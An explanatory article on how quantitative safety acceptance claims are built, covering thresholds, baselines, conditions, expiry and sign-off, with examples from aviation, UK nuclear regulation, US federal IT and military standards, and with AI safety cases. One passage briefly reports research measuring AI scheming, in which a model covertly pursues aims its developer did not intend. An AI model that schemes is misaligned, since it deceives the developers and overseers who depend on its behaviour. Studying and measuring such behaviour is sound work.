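# How quantitative safety claims are structured: thresholds, baselines, conditions, expiry and sign-off

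## What is a safety acceptance claim?

A safety acceptance claim is a statement that the risk from a system is low enough for a stated use, made so that someone can approve or refuse the system's deployment. The practice comes from industries where a failure can kill people or destroy property. British nuclear engineers have formally written safety cases, the documents that support such claims, since 1965, and the method later spread to aviation, rail, defence and offshore energy. Since 2024 researchers have worked on adapting it to the most capable AI systems, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

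*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines basic safety engineering terms for readers in AI. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm (its likelihood) with how bad the harm is (its severity).

Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and complete tasks on its own, change the production servers its customers depend on. The agent's access to those servers is a hazard, and a faulty configuration change is a hazardous event. The harm is an outage, whose severity depends on how long it lasts and how many customers it affects. Risk depends on both likelihood and severity, so a failure rate means little unless the severity is specified. One outage in a thousand runs might be tolerable if each lasts four seconds but ruinous if each lasts four days.

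Engineers remove a hazard if they can. If they cannot, they reduce the likelihood or severity of the harm, and the risk that remains is the residual risk. For example, the company might block the agent from deleting databases and have a person check every change to the payment systems, but some outages will still happen. The "risk owner", as Feakins and colleagues call this person, must then either accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it.

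### Measuring, arguing and accepting

Measuring a risk, arguing that it is low and accepting it are separate acts, though one sentence can easily blur them. Suppose a company wants to run an agent on its servers. It measures the risk by running the agent many times on a copy of the servers and counting the severe outages. To argue from that count that the risk is low on the real servers, the company gives reasons to think that the copy resembles them and that the test tasks resemble the daily work. An officer of the company accepts the risk by deciding to let the agent run, knowing that some outages will happen.

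One of these acts can succeed without the others. A count can be accurate while the argument based on it fails, because the test servers carried none of the real traffic. The officer can reject a sound argument because the company has just lost a large customer to an outage, or can sign despite a bad one.

Feakins and colleagues give an example from AI research. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that a training method reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, from over 10% to under 1% in their tests. Feakins and colleagues read this measurement as an implicit argument that the risk has fallen, and add that the remainder "may" count as residual risk that the developer accepts. The measurement does not establish whether the remaining rate is tolerable, and the developer cannot settle that by further testing.

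### The five parts

The server agent can carry a complete acceptance claim. The figures here are invented:

> Version 3 of an AI agent that changes a company's production servers causes a severe outage in at most 1 in 100,000 runs (95% confidence), provided the agent cannot delete databases and a person approves changes to payment systems. The rate for staff engineers in 2025 was 2 in 100,000. The claim holds for six months or until the model changes. The chief technology officer has accepted it.

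The more familiar sentence "the agent has been tested and is safe" can't be shown to be false, because it sets no limit on failures. Safe systems fail sometimes, so one outage doesn't contradict it, and neither do fifty. The longer claim does set a limit, so an auditor who counted 40 severe outages in the next million runs, where the claim allows for about 10, would have strong evidence against it.

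Five parts make the difference.

| Part | Wording in the server-agent claim | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | At most 1 severe outage in 100,000 runs (95% confidence) | How much harm would show that the claim is false? |
| Baseline | 2 in 100,000 for staff engineers in 2025 | Does using the agent make outages rarer or more common than they were? |
| Conditions | No power to delete databases; a person approves changes to payment systems | Does the claim cover the agent as the company runs it today? |
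| Validity window | Six months, or until the model changes | Can anyone still rely on the claim? |
| Signatory | The chief technology officer | Who decided that the remaining risk was worth taking, and who answers for that decision? |

The "95% confidence" is part of the threshold. It describes how strongly the testing supports the limit, not how the agent behaves on any given day. "Version 3" and the job it performs identify the system that the rest of the claim applies to.

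An agent can meet the threshold but fail against the baseline, or the reverse. At 1.5 outages in 100,000 runs, it would do better than the staff engineers but still exceed the limit. If the engineers had caused only 0.5 in 100,000, an agent exactly at the limit would double the outage rate. The conditions determine when the claim applies. If the company drops the human check on payment changes, the claim stops applying rather than becoming false, and the company is running the agent without a safety claim.

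The five-part form is a way of reading claims. It draws on several practices, and people who write acceptance claims do not generally use it as a template. Much of it already appears in ISO/IEC/IEEE's vocabulary standard *Systems and software engineering* (2019), which defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits the value of a clearly defined property, and the uncertainty about that value, for a stated duration and under stated conditions. These elements correspond to the threshold with its confidence level, the validity window and the conditions. The definition has no baseline or signatory. The baseline comes from comparative safety arguments, such as the argument that a new system is no worse than the old one, and the signatory comes from risk management, where someone has to take responsibility for the remaining risk.

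The standards bodies replaced that edition in December 2025. The new edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved, and adds in a note that assurance is by definition about a claim. So "the agent is assured" is as incomplete as "the agent is safe", because it leaves out the claim being assured.

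### Where the claim sits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The reader starts by presuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, using one of two common notations: Goal Structuring Notation or Claims, Arguments, Evidence.

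The top claim is at the top of the tree, with the context next to it. For the server agent, the top claim is the first sentence of the example, including its limit and conditions. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) is the part of the same series that covers assurance cases, the wider family to which safety cases belong. It lists what a context can contain: definitions of terms, basic assumptions, and references to documents about the system. The company would use the context to define a "run" and a "severe outage", perhaps as any failure that keeps customers out for more than an hour. Without that definition, the threshold would mean little, because the company could redefine severity after each incident.

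The smaller claims below the top claim should together be enough to establish it. They are that the outage rate on the test servers stays under the limit, that the test tasks match the mix of tasks in production, that the agent cannot get around the block on deleting databases, that the reviewers of payment changes catch bad ones, and that the 2025 figure for staff engineers counts the same kind of outage. The evidence for these claims is at the bottom of the tree and consists of test logs, a report from people who tried to break the block, review records and the incident register. Under the 2022 standard, each item of evidence also has its own scope, uncertainty and assumptions.

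The argument is the reasoning that connects these levels, and writers tend to leave it out. Feakins and colleagues found an example in a published safety-case template for AI and cyberattacks, which links test evidence directly to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" without explaining why the results justify it. Similarly, a log with no outages supports the server-agent claim only if someone also shows that the logged tasks were hard enough to cause an outage.

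The signatory is not part of this tree. A signature records what somebody decided after reading the outage rate and the argument, and it changes neither. The 2022 standard similarly separates the argument from the decision to accept it, since readers of an assurance case form their own conclusions about whether the evidence is sufficient. The standard also places no requirements on the quality of the contents, so a company could write a case that fully conforms but doesn't persuade any of its readers.

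### From the 2024 proposal to the 2026 templates

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, were early and influential advocates of using safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They divided a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In the process they described, the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and then it goes to decision-makers, such as a board of directors or a regulator.

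Their worked sketch contains most of the parts of an acceptance claim. Its objective sets a threshold with a unit and a severity: a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is unacceptable. Its scope covers a model that anyone with a free account can use, with an AI assistant that watches for misuse and alerts staff. The developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and for a set amount of further training. The case expires once the system exceeds those allowances, and the developer must then write a new one. The sketch has no baseline because the objective limits absolute risk, and it leaves out acceptance, which is the last step of the process and happens outside the document.

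The sketch supports its one-in-ten-million figure by arguing that the model stays below capability red lines, which are levels of dangerous ability that it must not reach. The developer sets these red lines after consulting experts. No step in this argument measures a probability per year. Buhl and colleagues offered the sketch as an illustration and did not claim that a case built this way would be sound. They also acknowledged that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, though most practitioners believe they do.

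In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies. Claims that a system is "no worse than" another often gave no quantitative limit and left unclear whether anyone had ever assessed the other system. At most 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring and governance after deployment.

Lee and colleagues responded with reusable patterns, including one for threshold-based claims. Its top claim is that a system meets a defined set of thresholds for deployment in a stated context. Beneath that claim, a deductive argument ties each threshold to something measurable, a statistical argument combines the results by a rule the developer fixes in advance, and a third argument justifies the choice of thresholds and which one takes priority when they conflict. The server-agent claim would fit this pattern, with the outage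 rate as its single threshold and the two restrictions on the agent as its context.

The other parts of the claim would have to come from other patterns in Lee and colleagues' library. The baseline comes from a pattern for marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds relative to a stated comparator. In that pattern, the developer shows with stated confidence that the new system is worse than the comparator by no more than a set margin. The end of the validity window comes from a pattern for systems that keep changing, in which the developer compares each update with the previous version and records who approved the revised case. Lee and colleagues expect developers to combine patterns, but a developer who uses only the threshold pattern gets a top claim with no comparison and no expiry.

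Lee and colleagues' own case study shows how much depends on exact wording. A government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of supplier bids with an AI model. Such bids have no correct scores, so the study measured how often the two reviewers in a pair were inconsistent across 200 synthetic cases. The rate was 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human and the AI. The top claim is that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one, and the acceptance threshold is 5%. However, the study applies this threshold to the difference between the two rates (−0.2 percentage points) in one place and to the 2.8% rate itself in another. The new process could pass with an inconsistency rate of 8% under the first reading or 5% under the second. Both are well above the human rate, so a process could meet the threshold even if the top claim were false. Two reviewers who agree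 can also both be wrong, which measuring consistency cannot detect.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, object to something more basic. Most safety cases for frontier AI, they argue, consist of reasons to release a finished model: the developer tested it and found nothing bad enough to stop. Aircraft engineers do test, but they call an aircraft safe because of design decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash." On this view a safety case should begin with the design and continue until the system retires. A case that somebody assembles at the end risks becoming what the field calls "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. (Buhl and colleagues did mention cases that start before development and change throughout a system's life, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, but only briefly.)

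This criticism applies to the server-agent claim too. The claim could have all five parts and still rest entirely on a week of tests before launch, because the five-part form governs only how the claim is worded. The safety case that Feakins and colleagues sketch themselves has the opposite problem. It covers controls during development, deployment and afterwards, but its top goal, "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact," has no rate, comparison or period. Taken literally, the goal would not be met if one catastrophe occurred in a thousand years. Feakins and colleagues partly explain the missing limits by pointing out that engineers in other fields derive their safety requirements from established regulations and standards, and frontier AI has few of these.

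### Whether a standard requires all five

The 2019 definition of a claim covers three of the five parts. Under the 2022 standard on assurance cases, an approval authority may set the top claim, or the developer may choose it for internal reasons.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, goes further on acceptance. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. Developers who sign up must write down and justify their criteria for accepting large-scale risks, describe who is responsible for managing them, and assess the risks in full before a model goes on the market and again when specified conditions arise. The ten commitments in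 the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* also include deciding whether to proceed and giving the EU's AI Office a report that the developer keeps up to date.

Most of the five parts have a looser counterpart there. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable but must define it in advance, in measurable tiers based on what a model can do. The threshold can therefore be a level of capability, whereas the server-agent claim uses a rate of harm. The example safety framework that the evaluation group METR (2025) wrote for developers includes something like a baseline, under a heading for "similarly safe or safer models". The commitments on responsibility call for clear roles at all levels of the company, which is less specific than putting one person's name under one claim.

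As worded, none of the ten commitments requires a single statement with a limit, a comparison, conditions, an end date and a signatory, and neither do the two ISO/IEC/IEEE documents. This finding does not cover all AI standards. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, and UL 4600, on autonomous products, have their own requirements.

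## What do complete acceptance statements look like in other fields?

Engineers in older safety fields rarely put all five parts in one sentence either. Aircraft manufacturers, nuclear operators, government computing offices and weapons programmes all get approval through several linked documents, so anyone checking a claim has to know which document holds which part. The fields also differ in which parts they specify. Aviation has a limit of one failure in a billion hours and no expiry date. The US government's framework for its own computer systems has no numerical limit on risk, but calls for a named official and a date or schedule for review.

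### Large aircraft: one in a billion per flight hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The regulation on aircraft systems, section 25.1309, states its central requirement in words: any catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. The figure of one in a billion is in the accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024). A manufacturer may use another method if the FAA accepts it.

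The FAA limits the probability of failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft that result from one or more failures and affect the aircraft or the people in or near it. The worse the effect, the lower the allowed probability. The limit is an average of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a major condition, which might injure passengers or add significantly to the crew's workload. It is about 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition, which might kill a small number of people, and about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, for a catastrophic condition, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft.

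The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur over the operating life of all aircraft of that type, divided by the total hours they fly. If a failure matters only during landing, averaging over a ten-hour flight would make the risk look ten times smaller, so the manufacturer has to divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight lasts. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the nominal limit for a catastrophic condition.

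**Where the figure came from.** The British aviation authority developed the reasoning for Concorde in the 1960s. It put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

- Severe accidents from all causes: 10⁻⁶ per flight hour
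- The tenth that systems cause: 10⁻⁶ × 1/10 = 10⁻⁷
- The share of each failure condition: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The last step was convenient because, without it, nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the overall target until the manufacturer had analysed every system and added up the results. *System Design and Analysis*, an older text from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), describes the figure of 100 as an assumption made "arbitrarily".

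The derivation also includes a baseline that the final number does not show. The JAA reasoned that systems in new designs should not cause serious accidents more often than systems in existing aircraft did. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, however, systems were causing about four accidents per 10 million hours, and the authorities chose a target of one because they wanted safety to improve. The limit therefore means "no worse than before" in the JAA's account and "about four times better" in the Federation's. Both accounts produce 10⁻⁹, so an auditor who has only the number cannot tell which was intended. The baseline aircraft also date from the 1960s. The FAA has kept the value because it judges that the safety aircraft achieve in service with these methods is still acceptable.

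Because the target is divided into a limit for each failure condition, the total risk also depends on how many conditions there are. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies 3,000 hours each per year for 25 years, or 75 million hours in total. A single failure condition exactly at the limit would be expected to occur 0.075 times, which fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable" as not anticipated during the whole life of an aircraft type. A hundred such conditions would be expected to cause 7.5 catastrophes. A type with 300 could have three times as many and still pass every individual test. For this reason, the FAA warns that its values are not goals for the accident rate.

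The figure holds only if the manufacturer builds the aircraft to the approved design, the airline operates it by approved procedures and mechanics maintain it by approved methods. Maintenance affects the calculation directly. For example, a catastrophe might require two failures, one in a main part and one in a backup that can fail without anyone noticing. If the backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having already failed, the main part may fail at most once per million hours to keep the risk of catastrophe within 10⁻⁹ per hour (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹). If the main part fails ten times as often, the chance that the backup has already failed must be ten times smaller. A backup that fails once per 100,000 hours stays within the 1 in 1,000 limit only if someone checks it at least every 100 hours, so the claim would not cover an airline that checked it every 1,000 hours.

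Manufacturers used to identify such inspections as industry practice. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that last revised section 25.1309, requires them to list the necessary tasks among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations. The FAA wrote the rule partly because its earlier regulations allowed it to certify an aircraft in which a hidden failure and just one more failure could cause an accident.

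Some of what the claim depends on is not quantified. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how often pilots or mechanics make mistakes. If the safety of a design depends on the crew responding to a warning, the manufacturer must verify that the crew will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. The manufacturer may then treat the response as successful in its analysis. The resulting 10⁻⁹ therefore describes the equipment, assuming people respond as planned, rather than the safety of the whole flight.

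The FAA also does not accept a low calculated probability as sufficient on its own. A single failure must not cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability, because designers have to assume that any one part can fail. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. These rules protect against errors in the model, which a lower probability from the same model would not do.

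Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Duration* rule for type certificates, the approval of a design lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets a termination date. The approval has no end date by default because a design does not wear out. The FAA deals separately with wear in individual aircraft and with problems that engineers discover in a design after approving it.

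Each aircraft has its own airworthiness certificate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Duration* rule, a standard certificate is effective only while the aircraft is registered in the United States and its owner has maintenance and alterations carried out according to the rules. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the agency issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* (2002) makes these directives legally enforceable. A fault found in one aircraft can therefore change the requirements for every operator of that type at any time.

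A design change also requires a review of the claim. At a minimum, the company making the change must check how it affects the existing safety assessment, which may produce only a one-line statement that the assessment still applies. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly everything again, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires a new type certificate.

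Some aviation approvals do have end dates where experience is limited. Provisional type certificates lapse after 24 or 12 months, depending on their class, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Duration* (1964) rule. Experimental certificates for research and development last at most three years before renewal. Open-ended approval makes sense for airliners because airlines fly many copies of the same design, and a regulator that learns of a fault can order changes to all of them.

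**Who signs.** Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compliance with applicable requirements* (2009), the manufacturer must show that it has met the requirements and certify in a statement that it has done so. The FAA then makes its own finding and issues the certificate. The regulation and its guidance have already set the acceptable level of risk, so both parties attest that the design meets that level, and neither has to declare that the remaining risk is worth taking.

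The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same severity classes and probabilities, which the two agencies deliberately aligned. In June 2026, EASA's *Official Publication* list showed Amendment 28, from December 2023, as the latest edition of CS-25, its specifications for large aeroplanes. EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2026) proposes further changes, including some to the safety assessment standards.

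### UK nuclear sites: two numbers and a continuing duty

*Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014, revised January 2020), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), guides inspectors as they judge an operator's safety case. It gives two numbers for each kind of harm, a basic safety level that a new facility should at least meet and a much stricter basic safety objective. Some of the main targets are listed below. Doses are in millisieverts (mSv), and an average person in Britain receives nearly 3 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources.

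| Harm | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly dose to an employee who works with radiation, in normal operation | 20 mSv (legal limit) | 1 mSv |
| Yearly dose to a person off the site, in normal operation | 1 mSv (legal limit) | 0.02 mSv |
| Risk of death from accidents for a person on the site | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 1 million per year |
| Risk of death from accidents for a person off the site | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 1 million per year |
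| Accidents on the site that kill 100 or more people, at once or eventually | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 10 million per year |

ONR also limits how often accidents of different sizes may occur, in steps like those in aviation. At the basic safety level, accidents that would expose someone off the site to between 0.1 and 1 mSv may occur up to once a year. Each tenfold increase in dose lowers the permitted frequency tenfold, down to once in 10,000 years for doses above 1,000 mSv.

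For the accident risks in the table, the level and the objective differ by a factor of 100, and operators and inspectors argue mostly about risks that fall between the two. Once a facility meets the objective, inspectors need not press for further improvements and can concentrate on whether the operator's analysis is valid. The operator still has a separate legal duty, covered in ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It can therefore meet every numerical target and still break the law by leaving out a cheap, effective safeguard.

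The upper number can also be a target rather than a legal limit. Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*, a consultancy's account of the 2006 edition, explains that the regulator renamed the "basic safety limit" a "basic safety level" and turned every criterion that was not a legal limit into a target. The 20 mSv worker dose is a legal limit, but the 1 in 10,000 risk of death is a target. An older plant that exceeds that target faces hard questions from inspectors but does not automatically have to close.

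ONR sets its targets per year, and several of its accident targets cover a whole site. Under a limit per flight hour, the expected number of accidents can grow as airlines fly more. But if an operator adds a second reactor to a site with a yearly limit, the limit stays the same and both reactors have to share it.

**The operator's duty.** The company that holds the site licence remains responsible for safety even after ONR gives its agreement. In the 1992 edition of the principles, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear sites, explained that the licence holder must submit a written safety case and update it periodically, while the regulator judges whether the case is adequate. The licence is not transferable, so a company that buys a plant has to obtain its own.

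The conditions of the claim come from the safety case. A standard licence condition requires the operator to identify the limits within which the plant is safe, and these become operating rules that staff must follow. For example, the safety case for a reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland allowed for up to 350 cracks in its graphite core. In 2018 the operator, EDF, estimated that there were more, and the reactor stayed shut until ONR accepted a new case in August 2020. ONR then permitted about six months of operation, and set this limit as an amount of energy because the graphite ages with use.

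**Periodic review.** A UK nuclear site licence has no end date, but another of its standard conditions requires the operator to review and reassess its safety cases periodically and systematically. In practice, operators carry out a full review about every ten years. They examine whether the plant still matches its safety case, how it has aged, what operators elsewhere have learned and how the design compares with modern standards. They must then show that the plant can run safely until the next review or identify what has to change. For reactors, ONR can also require its consent before a restart after a scheduled shutdown, which is a stronger check than the review alone.

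The review also introduces a baseline. The numerical targets limit absolute risk, but a reviewer compares a 1980s plant with current standards, and this test becomes more demanding as standards improve. An operator that met every target in 2015 could find in 2025 that newer plants have a safeguard its own plant lacks, and would then have to install it or explain why doing so isn't reasonably practicable.

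ONR names no individual as accepting the risk. Under its principles, the people in the company who are directly responsible for safety should own the safety case, but an outsider can still identify only the company. This works tolerably for nuclear sites because there are few of them, each has one licence holder, and inspectors know who runs it. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), issued for consultation, keeps a section on the risk framework and adds a chapter on maintaining design intent throughout a plant's life.

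### US federal information systems: a named official and a date

A US government agency needs a signed authorization to operate before it can run an information system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the procedure in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), also known as SP 800-37 Revision 2. According to NIST's FAQ on this step, a system that is already running also needs a valid authorization to continue.

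The agency first classifies the system as low, moderate or high impact, according to how much damage a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. The classification determines a starting set of security controls, such as rules on who can log in and what the system must record. The agency adjusts the controls, installs them and has an assessor check them. An authorizing official then receives the assessor's results, the security plan and a list of known but unfixed weaknesses, with a deadline for fixing each.

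The official can grant or refuse the authorization. According to NIST (2018), the decision document contains the terms and conditions of the authorization and either a termination date or a review schedule. It can also list events that would trigger an earlier review. This short document therefore contains three of the five parts of an acceptance claim: the conditions, the validity window and the signatory.

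An authorization template from the IRS, the US tax agency, authorizes a system for three years under terms and conditions set by the authorizing official. The official can change the termination date if concern about the system's security increases. The system can run before the risks identified in its assessment are resolved, but the form commits its signer to resolving them in good time and reporting progress at least quarterly.

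NIST defines the authorizing official as a senior official or executive who can take responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. The official may delegate nearly all the preparation, including reading the evidence and negotiating deadlines, but not the decision or the signature. Authorizing officials usually control the system's budget or are responsible for the work it supports. The person who accepts the risk can therefore usually pay to reduce it, and has to explain to colleagues if a refusal stops their work.

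The threshold is the least precise part. The official decides whether the risk to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the country is "acceptable", and NIST attaches no rate to that word. Low, moderate and high describe the damage from a breach, not how often breaches happen. An auditor can check whether the controls are in place and whether the agency has missed its deadlines, but not whether the risk was below the limit, because there isn't one. Two officials could therefore read the same evidence, reach opposite decisions and both comply with the framework.

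NIST has reasons to leave this open. Component failure rates stay fairly stable when measured over many flights, but attackers change their methods once they learn how a defence works. Agencies also run systems as different as a public website and a database of tax records, and a single limit on breaches per year would suit few of them. The framework relies instead on a person who knows the system and on regular opportunities to reconsider. That is easier to justify for a system its owner can disconnect within hours than for an aircraft, which nobody can disconnect in flight.

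The word "baseline" can mislead readers in this field, because a control baseline is the starting set of security measures for a low-, moderate- or high-impact system, not a level of risk to compare the new system with. An agency can meet its control baseline in full without knowing whether the system is safer than the paper files it replaced.

**Ongoing authorization.** A three-year term can be too long for software that changes every week. An agency that monitors a system closely enough can move to ongoing authorization, in which a review frequency replaces the termination date. Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*, guidance from a software company, quotes NIST's description of the process, in which the official reviews current information at the set frequency, decides whether the risk remains acceptable and, if it does, acknowledges that acceptance again. If the monitoring data stopped arriving,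 the official would have no basis for the next acknowledgement.

Under this framework, a federal agency could authorize the server agent from the invented claim with a full set of restrictions, an expiry date and an official's name, without stating how many outages the agent might cause.

### US military equipment: higher risks need more senior signatures

The US Department of Defense uses MIL-STD-882E, its standard practice for system safety, issued in 2012 and amended in 2023. Engineers list the hazards of a weapon, vehicle or other system, then place each one in a matrix according to how severe the harm could be and how likely it is.

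The top severity category, catastrophic, covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical harm includes a permanent partial disability or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal harm includes an injury that costs someone a day of work, and negligible harm is anything less. Likelihood runs from frequent, meaning likely to happen often during the life of one item, to improbable, meaning so unlikely that engineers can assume it may never happen during that time.

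| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The result determines who must accept the risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to the hazard. The programme manager can accept a medium or low risk. A serious risk goes to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and a high risk goes to the acquisition executive, the most senior procurement official in the Army, Navy, Air Force or other part of the department. These titles come from the department's acquisition policy, and the safety standard refers only to the appropriate authority under that policy.

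The matrix and the FAA's limits both plot severity against likelihood, but the matrix only determines how senior the person accepting a risk must be. If an airliner has a catastrophic failure condition at 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, the manufacturer has to change the design or persuade the FAA to make an exception. A military programme with a high risk needs a sufficiently senior person to sign for it, and the standard sets no level of risk above which nobody may sign.

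The matrix suits the armed forces because soldiers may need a vehicle urgently, and the risk of using it can be smaller than the risk of fighting without it. A fixed limit would rule out that trade-off, but under the matrix, someone with the authority to weigh both risks decides. Large risks are also inconvenient for programme managers, who have to explain them to a superior. For serious and high risks, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must formally concur, and must be of comparable rank to the official accepting the risk.

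**Units and exposure.** The main table describes likelihoods in words, over the life of one item, which might be a single flight for a missile and 30 years for a ship. Under the standard, numerical data are preferable where suitable data exist, and an appendix gives example ranges: "occasional" is a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and "remote" is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. A programme can adapt the definitions and the matrix with formal approval, so "serious" may not mean the same on two programmes.

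The width of these ranges matters because they determine who signs. Under the example figures, one potentially fatal hazard can be nearly a thousand times as likely as another, yet both count as remote and go to the same official. Who signs also depends on how engineers divide up the hazards. Suppose a fuel leak has a 2.1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone during the life of a vehicle. That is occasional and catastrophic, so the risk is high. If the engineers record it as three separate leaks, each with a 0.7 in 1,000 chance, each one is remote and the risk is only serious. The vehicle is as dangerous as before, but the acquisition executive no longer has to sign. An auditor therefore needs the full list of hazards and the reasons for separating them.

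**Software.** The standard classifies software by how much control it has rather than by its failure probability, because the probability that a single software function will fail is hard to determine and past data are a poor guide to it. Software that controls dangerous hardware with no chance for anyone to intervene is in the top category, and software that only supplies information to an operator is in a lower one. The degree of control and the severity of the possible harm together determine how thoroughly the developer must analyse and test the software. If a developer skips the work required for the most critical software, the programme has to record the resulting risk as high, which sends it to the acquisition executive.

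In aviation, the JAA similarly considered its probability methods not directly applicable to software, because nobody could feasibly assess how many errors remained after testing. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA has manufacturers match the rigour of development to the severity of a malfunction. In both fields, the probabilities apply mainly to hardware, while the claim about software concerns the development process.

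**How long an acceptance lasts.** A military risk acceptance doesn't usually expire on a calendar date. It covers a particular configuration of hardware and software during a particular event, such as a test, a demonstration or the delivery of equipment to troops, so a single system may need several acceptances. If accident reports or user feedback show that a hazard is more likely or more severe than previously thought, someone with the level of authority required for the revised risk has to accept it. The department keeps the supporting documents for the life of the system, so a later investigator can find out what the signatory knew. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft is the best-known warning that people can sign paperwork without anyone having understood the risk.

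### What each field leaves to another document

None of these frameworks requires the signed statement to include a baseline, although railway rules do include explicit comparisons with existing systems. In aviation, the comparison was used to derive the limit, and in British nuclear power it is repeated at each periodic review. Authorizing officials and military officers can weigh a system against the need for it, but neither framework requires them to record how risky the alternative would be. An auditor therefore can't tell from the signed document whether deployment made anyone safer.

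Precise thresholds and strict sign-off rules partly substitute for each other. Where regulators have fixed the acceptable risk in advance, as the FAA has, signatories only have to answer for whether the system meets it. Where the limit is vague or can be exceeded with permission, as in federal computing and defence, much more depends on who signs, and both fields have detailed rules about the signatory.

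Institutions also make it possible to leave out an end date. The FAA can omit one because mechanics inspect aircraft, airlines report faults and the agency can issue binding orders. ONR has site inspectors and periodic reviews. A company that copied the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ into its own claim would not gain this oversight. It would still have to decide who watches for faults, who can order a correction and what happens if nobody carries it out.

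| Instrument | Threshold | Baseline | Conditions | Validity window | Signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems: section 25.1309, AC 25.1309-1B and US certification rules | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition; the number is in guidance, not the regulation | None in the claim; older aircraft in the derivation | Approved design, operating procedures and maintenance | No end date for the design; directives, inspections and reviews of design changes | Manufacturer certifies compliance; FAA issues the certificate |
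| UK nuclear sites: ONR's principles and the site licence | Pairs of targets, such as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million per year for a person's risk of death from accidents | None in the targets; modern standards at each periodic review | Operating rules from the safety case | No end date for the licence; full review about every ten years | Licence holder, a company; ONR gives permission |
| US federal information systems: NIST SP 800-37 | "Acceptable" risk, with no rate | None; "control baseline" means a set of security measures | Terms and conditions in the authorization | Termination date or review schedule; specified events can bring the review forward | Authorizing official, by name |
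| US military equipment: MIL-STD-882E and acquisition policy | Four risk levels, with no upper limit on what an official may accept | None | Stated configuration and event | Until the event ends, the configuration changes or new data alter the risk | Official whose seniority depends on the risk level |

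## How is the threshold set?

A limit of 1 severe outage in 100,000 runs does not tell a company how many outages to expect. That also depends on exposure, meaning how often or how long people use the system. If the company runs the server agent 20,000 times a month, the agent completes 120,000 runs in the six months that the claim covers:

120,000 runs × 1/100,000 = 1.2 expected severe outages

If the company then uses the agent ten times as much, the expected number rises to 12, or about one every two weeks instead of one every five months. The agent is as reliable as before and still meets its threshold, but customers lose service ten times as often.

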